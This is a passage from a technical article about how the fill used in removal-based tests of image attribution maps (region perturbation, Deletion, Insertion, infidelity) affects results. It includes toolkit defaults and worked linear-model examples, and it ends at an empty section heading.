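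Samek and colleagues used squares of 9 by 9 pixels. Each covered 0.157% of the image, which corresponds to an input of 227 by 227 pixels. They overwrote the first 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and ignored the rest because they cared only about the order of the relevant squares. They repeated the process 10 times to reduce the effect of chance, using 5,040 photographs each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. Testing one attribution method on one collection therefore took about five million classifier runs.

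They compared three attribution methods with a random-ranking control. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP. They argue that the test doesn't favour it, because the test assumes only that a good map ranks pixels by relevance and doesn't use LRP's rule for dividing the score.

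Maps made from plain gradients did worse than random rankings on SUN397. The researchers attribute this to unreliable gradients, because the classifier was trained on MIT Places and SUN397 photographs differed from its training images. They didn't test whether gradient maps would also do worse than random rankings if the removed pixels were filled differently.

### The argument for noise

Samek and colleagues consider a region highly relevant if replacing its content "in arbitrary ways" lowers the score. They didn't want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. One can write their idea as an average over random replacements $\eta$:

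$$\text{relevance of } r \approx \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ with } \eta \text{ in region } r)\big].$$

The 10 repeats estimate this average. A black fill uses only one replacement, which changes nothing when the region is already black, even if the classifier relies heavily on that region.

Uniform noise makes every combination of pixel values equally likely, but almost all combinations look like speckle. A square of 9 by 9 pixels contains 81 independent draws per colour channel, and their average nearly always falls between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice the noise never produces a patch of blue sky or a piece of fur. The test therefore measures how the score responds to many versions of one kind of texture, which vary more than a single colour but much less than arbitrary image content.

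### How noise compared with other fills

In an appendix, Samek and colleagues compared four fills to find one that removes information and keeps the image realistic: uniform noise, Dirichlet noise, a Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels, and a constant fill. The constant fill gave each pixel the average colour at its position over all photographs, so neighbouring pixels could get slightly different values.

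Uniform noise is slightly too dark for the top of many photographs, where bright sky is common, so the researchers intended Dirichlet noise to fit better. A beta distribution would fit such data well for a single colour channel. Its usual extension to several channels, the Dirichlet distribution, produces values that add up to 1, but a pixel's three channels can add up to anything from 0 to 3. They therefore adapted a four-component version.

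To compare the fills, they ran the test in two orders. "Most relevant first" is the order described above. "Least relevant first" starts at the bottom of the ranking, so the score should stay high for as long as possible. A good fill should destroy the class when it covers relevant squares and leave it intact when it covers irrelevant ones. They measure this with the area between the perturbation curves, or ABPC:

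$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{least first}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{most first}}\big) \right\rangle.$$

The ABPC is the AOPC when the most relevant regions are removed first minus the AOPC when the least relevant regions are removed first. In the example with three squares, it is 0.425 − 0.275 = 0.15.

This comparison used SUN397 with LRP maps. Blur did badly because the classifier could still recognise the scene as more of the relevant squares were blurred. The constant fill didn't lower the score abruptly either. Both noise fills removed information effectively and had much larger ABPC values.

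This is decent evidence that noise removes more information than a blur or an average colour, but weaker evidence that it makes a better test. With noise, the score also fell faster when the least relevant squares were replaced first, so some of the damage comes from the noise itself rather than from the loss of important evidence. The ABPC doesn't penalise this enough, because it measures the absolute difference between the two curves. If a harsher fill doubles every drop in both orders, the ABPC doubles too, although the fill is no better at separating relevant squares from irrelevant ones. Samek and colleagues knew that both curves became steeper, but argued that the relative decline was much larger with noise.

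The comparison also covers only one collection of photographs and one attribution method. It can't show whether LRP would have beaten the other two methods with a constant fill.

### Deletion and Insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the Deletion and Insertion tests in *RISE*, a paper about an attribution method of the same name. Deletion removes all the pixels in order of importance, and Insertion adds them back in the same order.

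Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, give compact formulas for both. Let $N$ be the number of pixels, $M_k$ a mask that is 1 at the $k$ top-ranked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $b$ the fill. The images at step $k$ are

$$x^{(k)}_{\text{del}} = x \odot (1 - M_k) + b \odot M_k, \qquad x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}} = x \odot M_k + b \odot (1 - M_k),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The scores are averages of the class probability:

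$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{del}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}}\big).$$

These averages are areas under the curve, so a good map has a low Deletion score and a high Insertion score. On ImageNet with the ResNet50 network, the RISE method scored 0.108 on Deletion and 0.727 on Insertion. Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses a network's activations and gradients, scored 0.123 and 0.677.

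Petsiuk and colleagues used a different fill for each test. For Insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, where new pixels create fewer sharp edges than on a flat canvas. If the first pixels added to a flat canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may detect a balloon. They also note that the blurred canvas gave higher scores for every method. This is weak support for blurring, since a test has to separate good maps from bad ones, and some of the increase may come from information that survives the blur.

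The paper's Deletion test aims to mislead the classifier as quickly as possible. Blur was unsuitable because a good classifier can fill in small blurred areas from the surroundings and the remaining coarse detail. The test instead sets pixels to a constant value, which is grey in the text and 0 in the pseudocode. The two agree if the average colour has been subtracted from the network's input.

They report no results for noise. Noise might have been the better choice for Deletion by their own standard, since the score fell faster with noise than with average colours in the comparison by Samek and colleagues. For Insertion, noise would probably have the same drawback as a flat canvas, because a smooth oval also stands out against speckle.

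Deletion differs from region perturbation in that it removes single pixels, uses a different fill and continues until every pixel has been replaced. Later studies often stop early, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions some that use only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Stopping early limits the test to the top of the ranking, but in a full test many of the images are mostly fill.

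The size of the regions also matters. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently when they compute their maps, because tiny changes in pixel values can strongly affect a classifier. Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce maps with good Deletion and Insertion scores. They rank whole squares during training because the network could otherwise learn to exploit pixel-level artifacts.

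### How the two orders relate to Deletion and Insertion

Deletion removes the most relevant pixels first. Insertion produces the same images as a test that removes the least relevant pixels first, but in reverse order, provided that both use the same fill. When the removal test has only the top $k$ pixels left, its image consists of those pixels surrounded by fill, which is also the image at step $k$ of Insertion.

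If both tests use the same fill and thousands of steps, Insertion minus Deletion is almost the same as the ABPC over the whole image. This doesn't apply to the tests Petsiuk and colleagues ran, because they used blur in one and a constant in the other. With noise, the two measures nearly match in a single run only if both tests use the same noise image.

Removing the most relevant pixels first tests whether the highlighted features were necessary, according to the catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, a German AI research centre. Removing the least relevant pixels first tests whether the highlighted features are sufficient on their own. A map can pass one test and fail the other. If a photograph shows two goldfinches and the map highlights only one, that bird may be sufficient for the label but not necessary.

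The name "deletion" often causes confusion because it is used for removing either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked pixels first, and a score can't be interpreted without knowing which. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses the name for both orders, in separate tables. Its method, SEAMS, scores 0.257 when the top-ranked pixels are removed first (lower is better) and 68.1 out of 100 when the bottom-ranked pixels are removed first (higher is better). The code library attribench also offers both orders under the name Deletion, with most relevant first as the default.

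### What a noise fill needs that a constant does not

A constant fill needs one value per colour channel. A description such as "we replaced the pixels with noise" leaves several more choices unspecified, and some of them change the test considerably.

**Distribution, range and rescaling.** A common rescaling for ImageNet networks subtracts 0.485 from each red value and divides the result by 0.229, with similar figures for green and blue. The same random numbers produce very different pictures depending on whether they replace the pixels before or after this step. The table shows the results as raw red values between 0 and 1.

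| Noise | When drawn | Mean | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Before rescaling | 0.50 | 0.29 | Strong speckle over the full range |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | After rescaling | 0.60 | 0.07 | Faint speckle, all between 0.49 and 0.71 |
| Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Before rescaling, then clipped | 0.32 | 0.40 | Half the values are 0 and 16% are 1 |
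| Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | After rescaling | 0.49 | 0.23 | Close to the average and spread of the photographs, with 3% of values out of range |

Uniform noise after rescaling is nearly a flat grey, so anyone who uses it by accident is running something close to a constant-fill test.

Clipping brings Gaussian noise back into the valid range but concentrates values at the limits of that range. The effect is small when clipping changes 3% of the values and large when it changes two thirds of them. After rescaling, the limits differ by channel and are about −2.12 and 2.25 for red, so clipping to 0 and 1 at that stage would be a mistake.

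Samek and colleagues drew a new colour for every pixel in a square. Drawing one colour for the whole square instead gives a plain coloured tile, which has sharp edges but no speckle. From a distance, squares of pixel noise all look mid-grey, while tiles keep the full range of colours. Drawing one brightness value for each pixel and using it for all three channels gives grey speckle.

**Keeping or redrawing the noise.** In region perturbation, a square keeps its noise once the test has overwritten it. If a program instead redraws the noise over the whole covered area at every step, the score fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the map. The easy way to avoid this is to draw one full noise image at the start and reveal more of it at each step.

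Averaging over more noise draws helps most when the result for a single photograph matters. If a photograph's score varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging ten draws reduces the standard error to about 0.03.

For an average over many photographs, extra draws do much less. If $n$ is the number of photographs and $R$ the number of draws for each, the standard error of the average is

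$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{photos}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{draws}}^2 / R}{n}}.$$

With 5,040 photographs and standard deviations of 0.2 between photographs and 0.1 between noise draws, the standard error is 0.0031 with one draw per photograph and 0.0029 with ten. Ten draws take ten times the computing time but barely reduce the error, so testing more photographs would be a better use of that time.

The classifier has to run on each noise image separately before its outputs are averaged. Averaging the images first would turn the noise into a flat grey fill, which is a different test.

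A fixed random seed lets others reproduce the scores. It also lets a researcher test every attribution method with the same noise images, so that no method scores higher because it happened to get favorable noise. But the program shouldn't reset the seed for each photograph, because every photograph would then get the same noise image, and the quirks of that image wouldn't average out over the collection.

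### What the toolkits do by default

Many researchers use ready-made code, which applies its default fill unless they change it. Quantus, a Python library for evaluating explanations, includes region perturbation and cites the paper by Samek and colleagues, but its default settings don't reproduce the paper's test. The default fill is black, and the code overwrites 100 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, or 12.8% of a 224 by 224 image. The documentation also marks lower scores as better, whereas a higher AOPC is better.

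Xplique, a toolkit for TensorFlow models, uses 0 as the fill for both Deletion and Insertion, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred copy for Insertion. Both tests cover the whole image in 10 steps by default, so each step changes about a tenth of it. The first two steps together change at least as much of the image as the entire test by Samek and colleagues.

*Captum: A Unified and Generic Model Interpretability Library for PyTorch* describes two metrics, infidelity and max-sensitivity, neither of which is a removal test. Infidelity compares the change in the model's output that a map predicts with the change that occurs when someone alters the image. Users write the function that alters the image, so Captum has no default fill.

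| Test | Default fill | Default procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Quantus, region perturbation | "black" | 100 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, most relevant first |
| Quantus, pixel flipping | "black" | One feature at a time |
| Xplique, Deletion | 0 | Whole image in 10 steps |
| Xplique, Insertion | 0 | Whole image in 10 steps |
| Captum, infidelity | None | Users supply the function |

The colour used for "black" can vary. Quantus calculates its "black", "white" and "mean" values from the image array it receives, so the fill can change from one photograph to the next. In Xplique, the colour that 0 represents depends on how the image is rescaled.

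Xplique and Quantus can both replace pixels with noise. Xplique accepts a function in place of the fixed value, and the region perturbation test in Quantus has a "uniform" option. The Quantus documentation also lists "random", but the helper function that supplies the values has no such option, so "uniform" is safer. The documentation doesn't specify whether "uniform" draws a new value for every pixel or one for the whole patch. The test has no setting for repeats or a seed, so users have to handle both in their own code.

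Quantus has functions called `gaussian_noise` and `uniform_noise`, but they add noise to the pixels instead of replacing them. By default, the Gaussian version has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the uniform version adds at most 0.02 in either direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, those changes are nearly invisible. A removal test that used either function with its default settings would remove almost nothing, so even an excellent map would appear to have no effect on the score.

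Quantus' *User guidelines* list the perturbation function among the settings that usually affect results significantly. They also advise reading a metric's original publication before using it.

### Fills in recent papers

Some tests still used noise years after region perturbation appeared, including those by Goh and colleagues in 2020 and Haug and colleagues in 2021. Several papers from 2026 use constant values or blur instead. Kavak and Wachinger fill removed pixels with an average colour, as does *What Pixels Are Enough?*, which starts its Insertion test from grey.

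Schinagl and colleagues average their scores over three fills: black, the average ImageNet colour, and a blurred copy of the photograph. This is better than relying on one fill, but the average alone can mislead, because a method that does very well with one fill and poorly with another may score the same as one that does reasonably well with all three. They give the separate results in a supplement and acknowledge that Deletion and Insertion are sensitive to the choice of fill.

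ROAD is a removal test that estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds only a little noise. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses it as a second test because constant fills can produce images unlike the training data. In one version, ROAD keeps only the 10% of pixels that a map ranks highest and estimates the rest. SEAMS retained a class probability of 74.2% on the network ViT-B/16, compared with 56.4% for the next best method.

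## Why the fill can decide which method wins

Two research groups could run Deletion on the same classifier and attribution maps, one with a black fill and the other with noise, and reach opposite conclusions about which map is better without either group making a mistake. This can happen even when the classifier is a weighted sum of three pixels, which is simple enough to check by hand.

### The best order for a linear model

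Take a linear model with $d$ pixels,

$$f(x) = w \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i,$$

where the weight $w_i$ determines how strongly pixel $i$ affects the score. Now overwrite pixel $i$ with a value that has mean $\mu$. The value can be random, or it can be a fixed colour, in which case it always equals $\mu$. On average, the score falls by

$$c_i = (x_i - \mu)\,w_i.$$

If $c_i$ is negative, the score rises.

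In a linear model, these drops add up. If the test overwrites the pixels in the order $u_1, \dots, u_d$, the expected score after $k$ steps is $f(x)$ minus the first $k$ drops. Adding the scores after every step gives the Deletion sum:

$$D(u) = d\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\,c_{u_j}.$$

The first pixel's drop lowers all $d$ scores, while the last pixel's drop lowers only the final one. A lower Deletion sum is better, so the largest drops should come first.

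This is a case of the rearrangement inequality, which states that the sum of the products of two lists is largest when both lists are sorted in the same order. Suppose a pixel with a smaller drop comes just before a pixel with a larger one. Swapping them changes only the image between their two removals, and the expected score of that image falls by the difference between the drops. Every such swap lowers the Deletion sum, and repeating them puts the drops in descending order, so no attribution map can do better than one that ranks the pixels by $(x_i - \mu)w_i$.

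The photograph determines $x_i$ and the classifier determines $w_i$, but whoever runs the test chooses $\mu$.

### Three pixels, two opposite rankings

Let the photograph be $x = (0.9, 0.4, 0.6)$ and the weights $w = (1, 4, 2)$, so that the score is $0.9 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 3.7$. A black fill has mean $\mu = 0$, and uniform noise between 0 and 1 has mean $\mu = 0.5$.

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Drop with black | Expected drop with noise |
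|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

With black, the best order is 2, 3, 1. The score goes to 2.1, 0.9 and 0, for a Deletion sum of 3.0. The worst of the six possible orders is 1, 3, 2, which gives 2.8, 1.6 and 0, for a sum of 4.4.

With noise, the order 2, 3, 1 gives expected scores of 4.1, 3.9 and 3.5, which sum to 11.5. The order 1, 3, 2 gives 3.3, 3.1 and 3.5, which sum to 9.9, so the best and worst orders have swapped places.

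Pixel 2, which has the largest weight, causes most of the change. It is darker than mid-grey, so noise brightens it on average and raises the score, while a black fill can only darken it.

The reversal depends on the mean of the fill, not on its randomness. With a flat grey fill, four of the six possible orders are best at some brightness: 2, 3, 1 up to 0.2; 3, 2, 1 from 0.2 to about 0.23; 3, 1, 2 from about 0.23 to 0.3; and 1, 3, 2 from 0.3 to white.

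Each of these rankings is correct about the classifier. Pixel 2 contributes the most to the score when the baseline is a black image, and it lowers the score when the baseline is mid-grey.

### Matching the reference to the fill

In a linear model, the gradient is $w_i$ everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives pixel $i$ an attribution of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. If the reference value $x'_i$ equals the mean of the fill, this attribution equals the drop $c_i$. Integrated Gradients therefore produces the best possible ranking for a black fill when its reference is black, and for uniform noise when its reference is mid-grey. In the three-pixel example, either version could come first or last, depending on the fill.

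The same is true of SHAP, which averages a pixel's contribution over many combinations of the other pixels. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, gives its attribution for a linear model with independent inputs as $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. Ranking pixels by this value works best for a test that fills each pixel with its average value over the dataset.

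Methods without an explicit reference can also match a fill. According to Sarpong and Commey, every additive attribution method has a reference point, even if only an implicit one. Gradient×Input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, has an implicit reference of zero. When the dataset mean is subtracted from the inputs, zero represents the mean colour, so the method matches a mean-colour fill better than a black one.

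A matching reference and fill also miss the same pixels. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) prove that, for any model, adding a pixel that already has the fill's value to the set of important pixels changes neither the Deletion score nor the Insertion score. The killer whale map made with a black reference left out the animal's black parts, and Deletion with a black fill can't detect this omission because painting those parts black doesn't change the image.

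### Evidence from trained networks

Covert and colleagues used 100 handwritten digits to test the effect of matching. They used several ways of removing pixels, both to compute SHAP-style attributions and to score the resulting maps. These included setting the pixels to zero and using a surrogate, a second network trained to estimate the first network's output from an incomplete digit. Their curves plot the network's error instead of its confidence, so a good map has low Insertion and high Deletion.

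| Removal inside the method | Insertion, zero fill | Deletion, zero fill | Insertion, surrogate | Deletion, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.134 | 10.286 | 0.100 | 0.466 |
| Uniform noise | 0.424 | 5.003 | 0.038 | 0.720 |
| Surrogate | 0.347 | 4.443 | 0.014 | 3.151 |

The zero-based maps did best with the zero fill, and the surrogate-based maps did best with the surrogate. The noise-based maps won neither comparison, but no test used noise as the fill, so these maps never had the advantage of a matching fill.

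Matching may not explain the whole result. Covert and colleagues also tested the maps with a separate network trained to classify digits with missing pixels. The surrogate-based maps scored best again, with a Deletion score of 3.728 against 0.690 for the zero-fill maps. But they don't consider this test neutral, because the surrogate and the new network both approximate the same way of removing pixels. They also note that it measures how much information the pixels contain rather than how the original network uses them.

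Hsieh and colleagues kept the maps fixed and varied the fill. They had noticed that Integrated Gradients and SHAP, both with a zero reference, did poorly in a test that used uniform noise as the fill, and they suspected that the mismatch between reference and fill was the reason. Expected gradients, another method they tested, averages over several references. These are their Insertion scores for handwritten digits, where higher is better.

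| Fill | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Expected gradients | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 803 | 657 | 450 | 121 |
| 0.25 | 424 | 413 | 341 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 318 | 137 | 382 | 49 |
| 0.75 | 205 | 79 | 286 | 67 |
| 1 (white) | 207 | 90 | 276 | 81 |
| Uniform noise | 177 | 126 | 229 | 52 |

The two zero-reference methods did better than expected gradients when the fill was dark, but worse when it was mid-grey, light or noise. SHAP's Deletion score, where lower is better, changed even more. It was 66 with a black fill, the best of all the methods tested, and 648 with a white fill, worse than the random ranking's 496.

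Handwritten digits are an extreme case because most of the image is already black, so a black fill leaves that part unchanged. On ImageNet photographs the pattern was weaker. Integrated Gradients still had its best Insertion ranks with the darker fills, but SHAP's Deletion score was among the best three with every fill. The researchers suspect that SHAP's noisy ImageNet maps highlighted pixels that happen to disrupt the network rather than pixels with meaningful content.

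A researcher can also raise a method's score without improving its explanations by matching the reference to the fill. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) tried several references for its own method and found little visible difference in the maps but a significant difference in the scores. Black and blurred references scored best, which the paper attributes to their match with the black fill in Deletion and the blurred fill in Insertion. Sturmfels and colleagues had earlier seen a blur reference benefit from a blurred fill, but a match doesn't guarantee a win, since Tan's maximum-entropy reference narrowly lost despite having one.

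Some methods go further and train on the test itself. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to produce rankings that directly optimise the area under the Insertion or Deletion curve. This training has to remove pixels, so it also requires a choice of fill. A good score with the same fill shows that the training worked, but a score with a different fill would be more informative about the classifier.

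### How noise differs from mid-grey

In a linear model, uniform replacement noise and a flat mid-grey fill give the same expected score at every step, because the expected score depends only on the mean of the fill. Noise adds only random variation, so computing the same result with it takes longer.

That variation can be large enough to reverse a comparison. In the three-pixel example, the order 1, 3, 2 is better on average with noise. But if the test draws one noise image for both orders, the order 2, 3, 1 gets the lower Deletion sum in 30% of draws. A mid-grey fill gives the expected result in a single run.

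In a nonlinear model, the average can differ as well. Let $z$ be the photograph with the removed pixels set to the mean of the noise, let $S$ be the set of removed pixels, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and not too strong, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{noise fill})\big] \approx f(z) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}(z).$$

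The first-order terms vanish because the noise is as likely to be above its mean as below it. The remaining term depends on curvature, or how much the gradient changes as a pixel gets brighter. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) derives the same term for noise added during training. For uniform noise, $\sigma^2$ is 1/12, so the term is 1/24 of the summed second derivatives.

Suppose a model contains a texture detector, $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which responds when two neighbouring pixels differ. With a grey fill, both pixels are 0.5 and the detector returns 0. With independent uniform noise, it returns 1/6 on average. If both pixels get the same random colour, it returns 0 again, so the detector's response depends on whether the noise is independent between pixels as well as on how strong it is.

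The formula is only a rough guide for image networks. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere because its curvature is concentrated in sharp bends. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, a grey fill gives 0 and uniform noise gives an average of 1/8, but the formula can't predict this difference because the bend lies at mid-grey. Uniform noise over the full range is also too strong for an approximation that assumes small changes.

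The digit experiments by Hsieh and colleagues included a method that occludes one pixel at a time with zero. Its Deletion score was worse than a random ranking's with a mid-grey fill (425 against 393) but better with uniform noise (275 against 312). A linear model would have predicted the same expected scores for both fills.

### The propositions of Picard and colleagues

Picard and colleagues also use a linear model to argue that the fill determines which method wins. Their first proposition is that with a zero fill, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE all have the best possible Deletion score.

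This is correct, provided the methods use zero as their reference. The best order then ranks pixels by $w_i x_i$, and all four methods produce that order. Occlusion sets a pixel to zero and records the drop, which is $w_i x_i$. RISE averages the score over random masks that keep the pixel, which gives half of $w_i x_i$ plus a term that is the same for every pixel. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already proved that Gradient×Input, Occlusion, LRP and a zero-reference version of DeepLIFT, which also passes the score back through the network, are identical in a linear model.

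In the second proposition, Picard and colleagues add uniform noise to the pixel instead of replacing its value, and they conclude that Saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal. Saliency is the plain gradient, and in a linear model both methods return the weights $w_i$, so they are claiming that the pixels with the largest weights should come first.

With the noise as they define it, the result comes out the other way round. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so it brightens each pixel by 0.5 on average and raises the expected score by $w_i/2$. The Deletion sum becomes

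$$D(u) = d\,f(x) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(d - j + 1)\,w_{u_j}.$$

The sum now has a plus sign in front of it, so putting the smallest weights first gives the lowest total. In the three-pixel example, Saliency's order of 2, 3, 1 is now the worst possible ranking. It gives expected scores of 5.7, 6.7 and 7.2, for a sum of 19.6, while the opposite order gives 4.2, 5.2 and 7.2, for a sum of 16.6.

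The error seems to come from a missing minus sign. In the proof for the zero fill, Picard and colleagues leave out the minus sign in front of the sum but still reach the correct descending order. In the proof for noise, the sum really is positive, but they use the descending order again.

The proposition would still fail if the noise had a mean of zero, because the expected score would stay at 3.7 after every step and all six orders would tie at 11.1. Saliency would be optimal if the noise darkened the pixels, for example with uniform draws between −1 and 0, because darkening each pixel would lower the expected score in proportion to the pixel's weight.

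The proposition also doesn't cover the replacement noise in their experiments. For that fill, sorting pixels by $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$ gives the best order, which generally differs from the rankings of both Saliency and Gradient×Input. In the three-pixel example, both methods rank the pixels 2, 3, 1, which is the worst order for replacement noise.

Their broader conclusion, that the best order depends on the fill even in a linear model, still holds. The first proposition and the example with replacement noise are enough to establish it.

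### Where the linear model stops helping

The linear argument works because removing a given pixel causes the same drop in the score, whatever the test has already removed. This isn't true of a nonlinear model. If a classifier can recognise a dog from either ear, removing one ear may leave the score unchanged, while removing both makes it collapse. Sorting the pixels by their individual drops would then rank both ears low.

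There may be no ranking that is best at every step. Møller and colleagues show that if the best set of pixels of each size contains the next smaller best set, then the ranking with the largest area under the Insertion curve has inserted the best set at every step. Additive models satisfy this condition, but deep networks need not. Suppose that region A alone gives a score of 0.5, while regions B and C each give 0 alone but 1 together. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C. Inserting A, B, C gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and inserting B, C, A gives 0, 1 and 1. Both orders have a sum of 2, although they rank different regions as most important.

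If the model is linear, Insertion is also redundant. When both tests use the same fill, the Deletion and Insertion images at each step split the photograph's pixels between them, so their scores always add up to the photograph's score plus the fill's score. The order with the lowest Deletion sum therefore has the highest Insertion sum, and both tests should be equally sensitive to the fill. On a ResNet50, however, Picard and colleagues found that Insertion rankings were much steadier than Deletion rankings.

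Finally, a linear model applies the same weights to an image whether or not it looks natural, so the fill affects the score only through its pixel values. A deep network can also respond to the edges of a grey square or the texture of a patch of speckle, and the mean $\mu$ contains no information about either.

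## Scoring a map against a noisy reference

Deletion and Insertion use only a map's ranking of the pixels, so multiplying every score by ten does not change their results. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that uses the scores themselves. It treats the map as a prediction of how much the classifier's output will change when the photograph changes, and measures how far off the prediction is.

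Let $\phi$ be the map and $I$ a random perturbation, meaning a list of amounts to subtract from the pixels. The infidelity of the map is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The product $I\cdot\phi$ is the predicted drop, calculated by multiplying each pixel's change by its score in the map and adding up the results. The term in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower values of the metric are better, and 0 is perfect.

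The definition leaves the choice of $I$ open. With $I = x - x_0$, the altered image $x - I$ is a fixed reference $x_0$, such as a black image. In the noisy-baseline version,

$$I = x - (x_0 + \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for each pixel. The altered image is then $x_0 + \varepsilon$. This is replacement noise that covers the whole photograph, and it belongs to the test, whatever reference image the attribution method used to make the map.

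Completeness is the rule that attributions add up to the difference in score between photograph and reference. Yeh and colleagues add the noise because this rule depends on one exact reference and doesn't account for noise in the photograph or the reference. They call their version a robust variant of completeness, since a map has to come close to the right total for many slightly different references.

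### One equation or many

With a fixed reference, $I$ has only one possible value, so the test imposes one equation:

$$\sum_i (x_i - x_{0,i})\,\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_0).$$

This is completeness, with $(x_i - x_{0,i})\,\phi_i$ as the attribution of pixel $i$. Any map that satisfies it scores 0, however it distributes the attribution among the pixels.

In the three-pixel model, the weights $w = (1, 4, 2)$ give the photograph $(0.9, 0.4, 0.6)$ a score of 3.7. With a black reference, the map $\phi = w$ correctly predicts a drop of 3.7. The pixel values add up to 1.9, so a map of $3.7/1.9 \approx 1.947$ everywhere also predicts 3.7. Both maps score 0, although the second has the same value at every pixel.

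Noise separates them. For the equal-score map, the predicted drop minus the actual drop is now

$$1.947\Big(1.9 - \sum_i \varepsilon_i\Big) - \Big(3.7 - \sum_i w_i\varepsilon_i\Big) = \sum_i (w_i - 1.947)\,\varepsilon_i,$$

and the average of its square is

$$\sigma^2\big[(1 - 1.947)^2 + (4 - 1.947)^2 + (2 - 1.947)^2\big] \approx 5.11\,\sigma^2.$$

At $\sigma = 0.2$ that is 0.205. For $\phi = w$, every term is zero, so this map still scores 0.

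To find the best map in general, set the derivative of the infidelity with respect to $\phi$ to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[I I^{\mathsf T}]\,\phi = \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big].$$

This is an ordinary least-squares regression of the drop in score on the perturbation. If the matrix on the left is invertible, there is exactly one solution:

$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}[I I^{\mathsf T}]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big].$$

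Yeh and colleagues rewrite the drop as $I\cdot\mathrm{IG}(I)$, where $\mathrm{IG}(I)$ is the average gradient along the straight path from $x - I$ to $x$. They describe the result as a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients, similar to SmoothGrad but weighted by $I I^{\mathsf T}$.

Write $d = x - x_0$. With a fixed reference, the matrix is $d d^{\mathsf T}$, which has rank one and no inverse. With noise, it is $d d^{\mathsf T} + \sigma^2 \mathrm{Id}$, where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. For any nonzero vector $v$,

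$$v^{\mathsf T}\big(d d^{\mathsf T} + \sigma^2 \mathrm{Id}\big)v = (d\cdot v)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert v\rVert^2 > 0,$$

so the inverse exists for any $\sigma$ above zero, and the best map is unique.

### The best map is partly a copy of the photograph

A unique answer isn't necessarily a good explanation. Let $D = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x_0 + \varepsilon)]$ be the average drop. Because the noise has a mean of zero, the infidelity splits exactly into two parts:

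$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = (d\cdot\phi - D)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big[f(x_0 + \varepsilon) - \varepsilon\cdot\phi\big].$$

The squared term measures completeness against the average noise image. The variance term measures how well the map predicts differences in score between noise images, and doesn't involve the photograph. The test runs the classifier on the complete photograph and on noise images, but never on the photograph with a part missing.

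For Gaussian noise, the best map has a simple form. A standard identity gives $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x_0 + \varepsilon)] = \sigma^2 g$, where $g = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x_0 + \varepsilon)]$ is the average gradient at the noise images. Substituting this into the regression gives

$$\phi^* = g + \frac{D - d\cdot g}{\lVert d\rVert^2 + \sigma^2}\,d.$$

For a given class and reference, $g$ is the same for every photograph. The other term is a multiple of $x - x_0$. With a black reference, this is a brighter or darker copy of the photograph, or a negative of it. In a linear model this term is zero and $g = w$, so the best map is correct. In a deep network, the gradient at a noise image may have little to do with how the network recognised this goldfinch.

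Yeh and colleagues show some of these best maps for handwritten digits. The digit is clearly visible, along with areas that would raise the score if they were brighter, such as the space above a 6. They count this in favour of the maps. But the digit may be visible simply because of the formula, which would put a copy of it into the map of almost any nonlinear network.

### The strength of the noise

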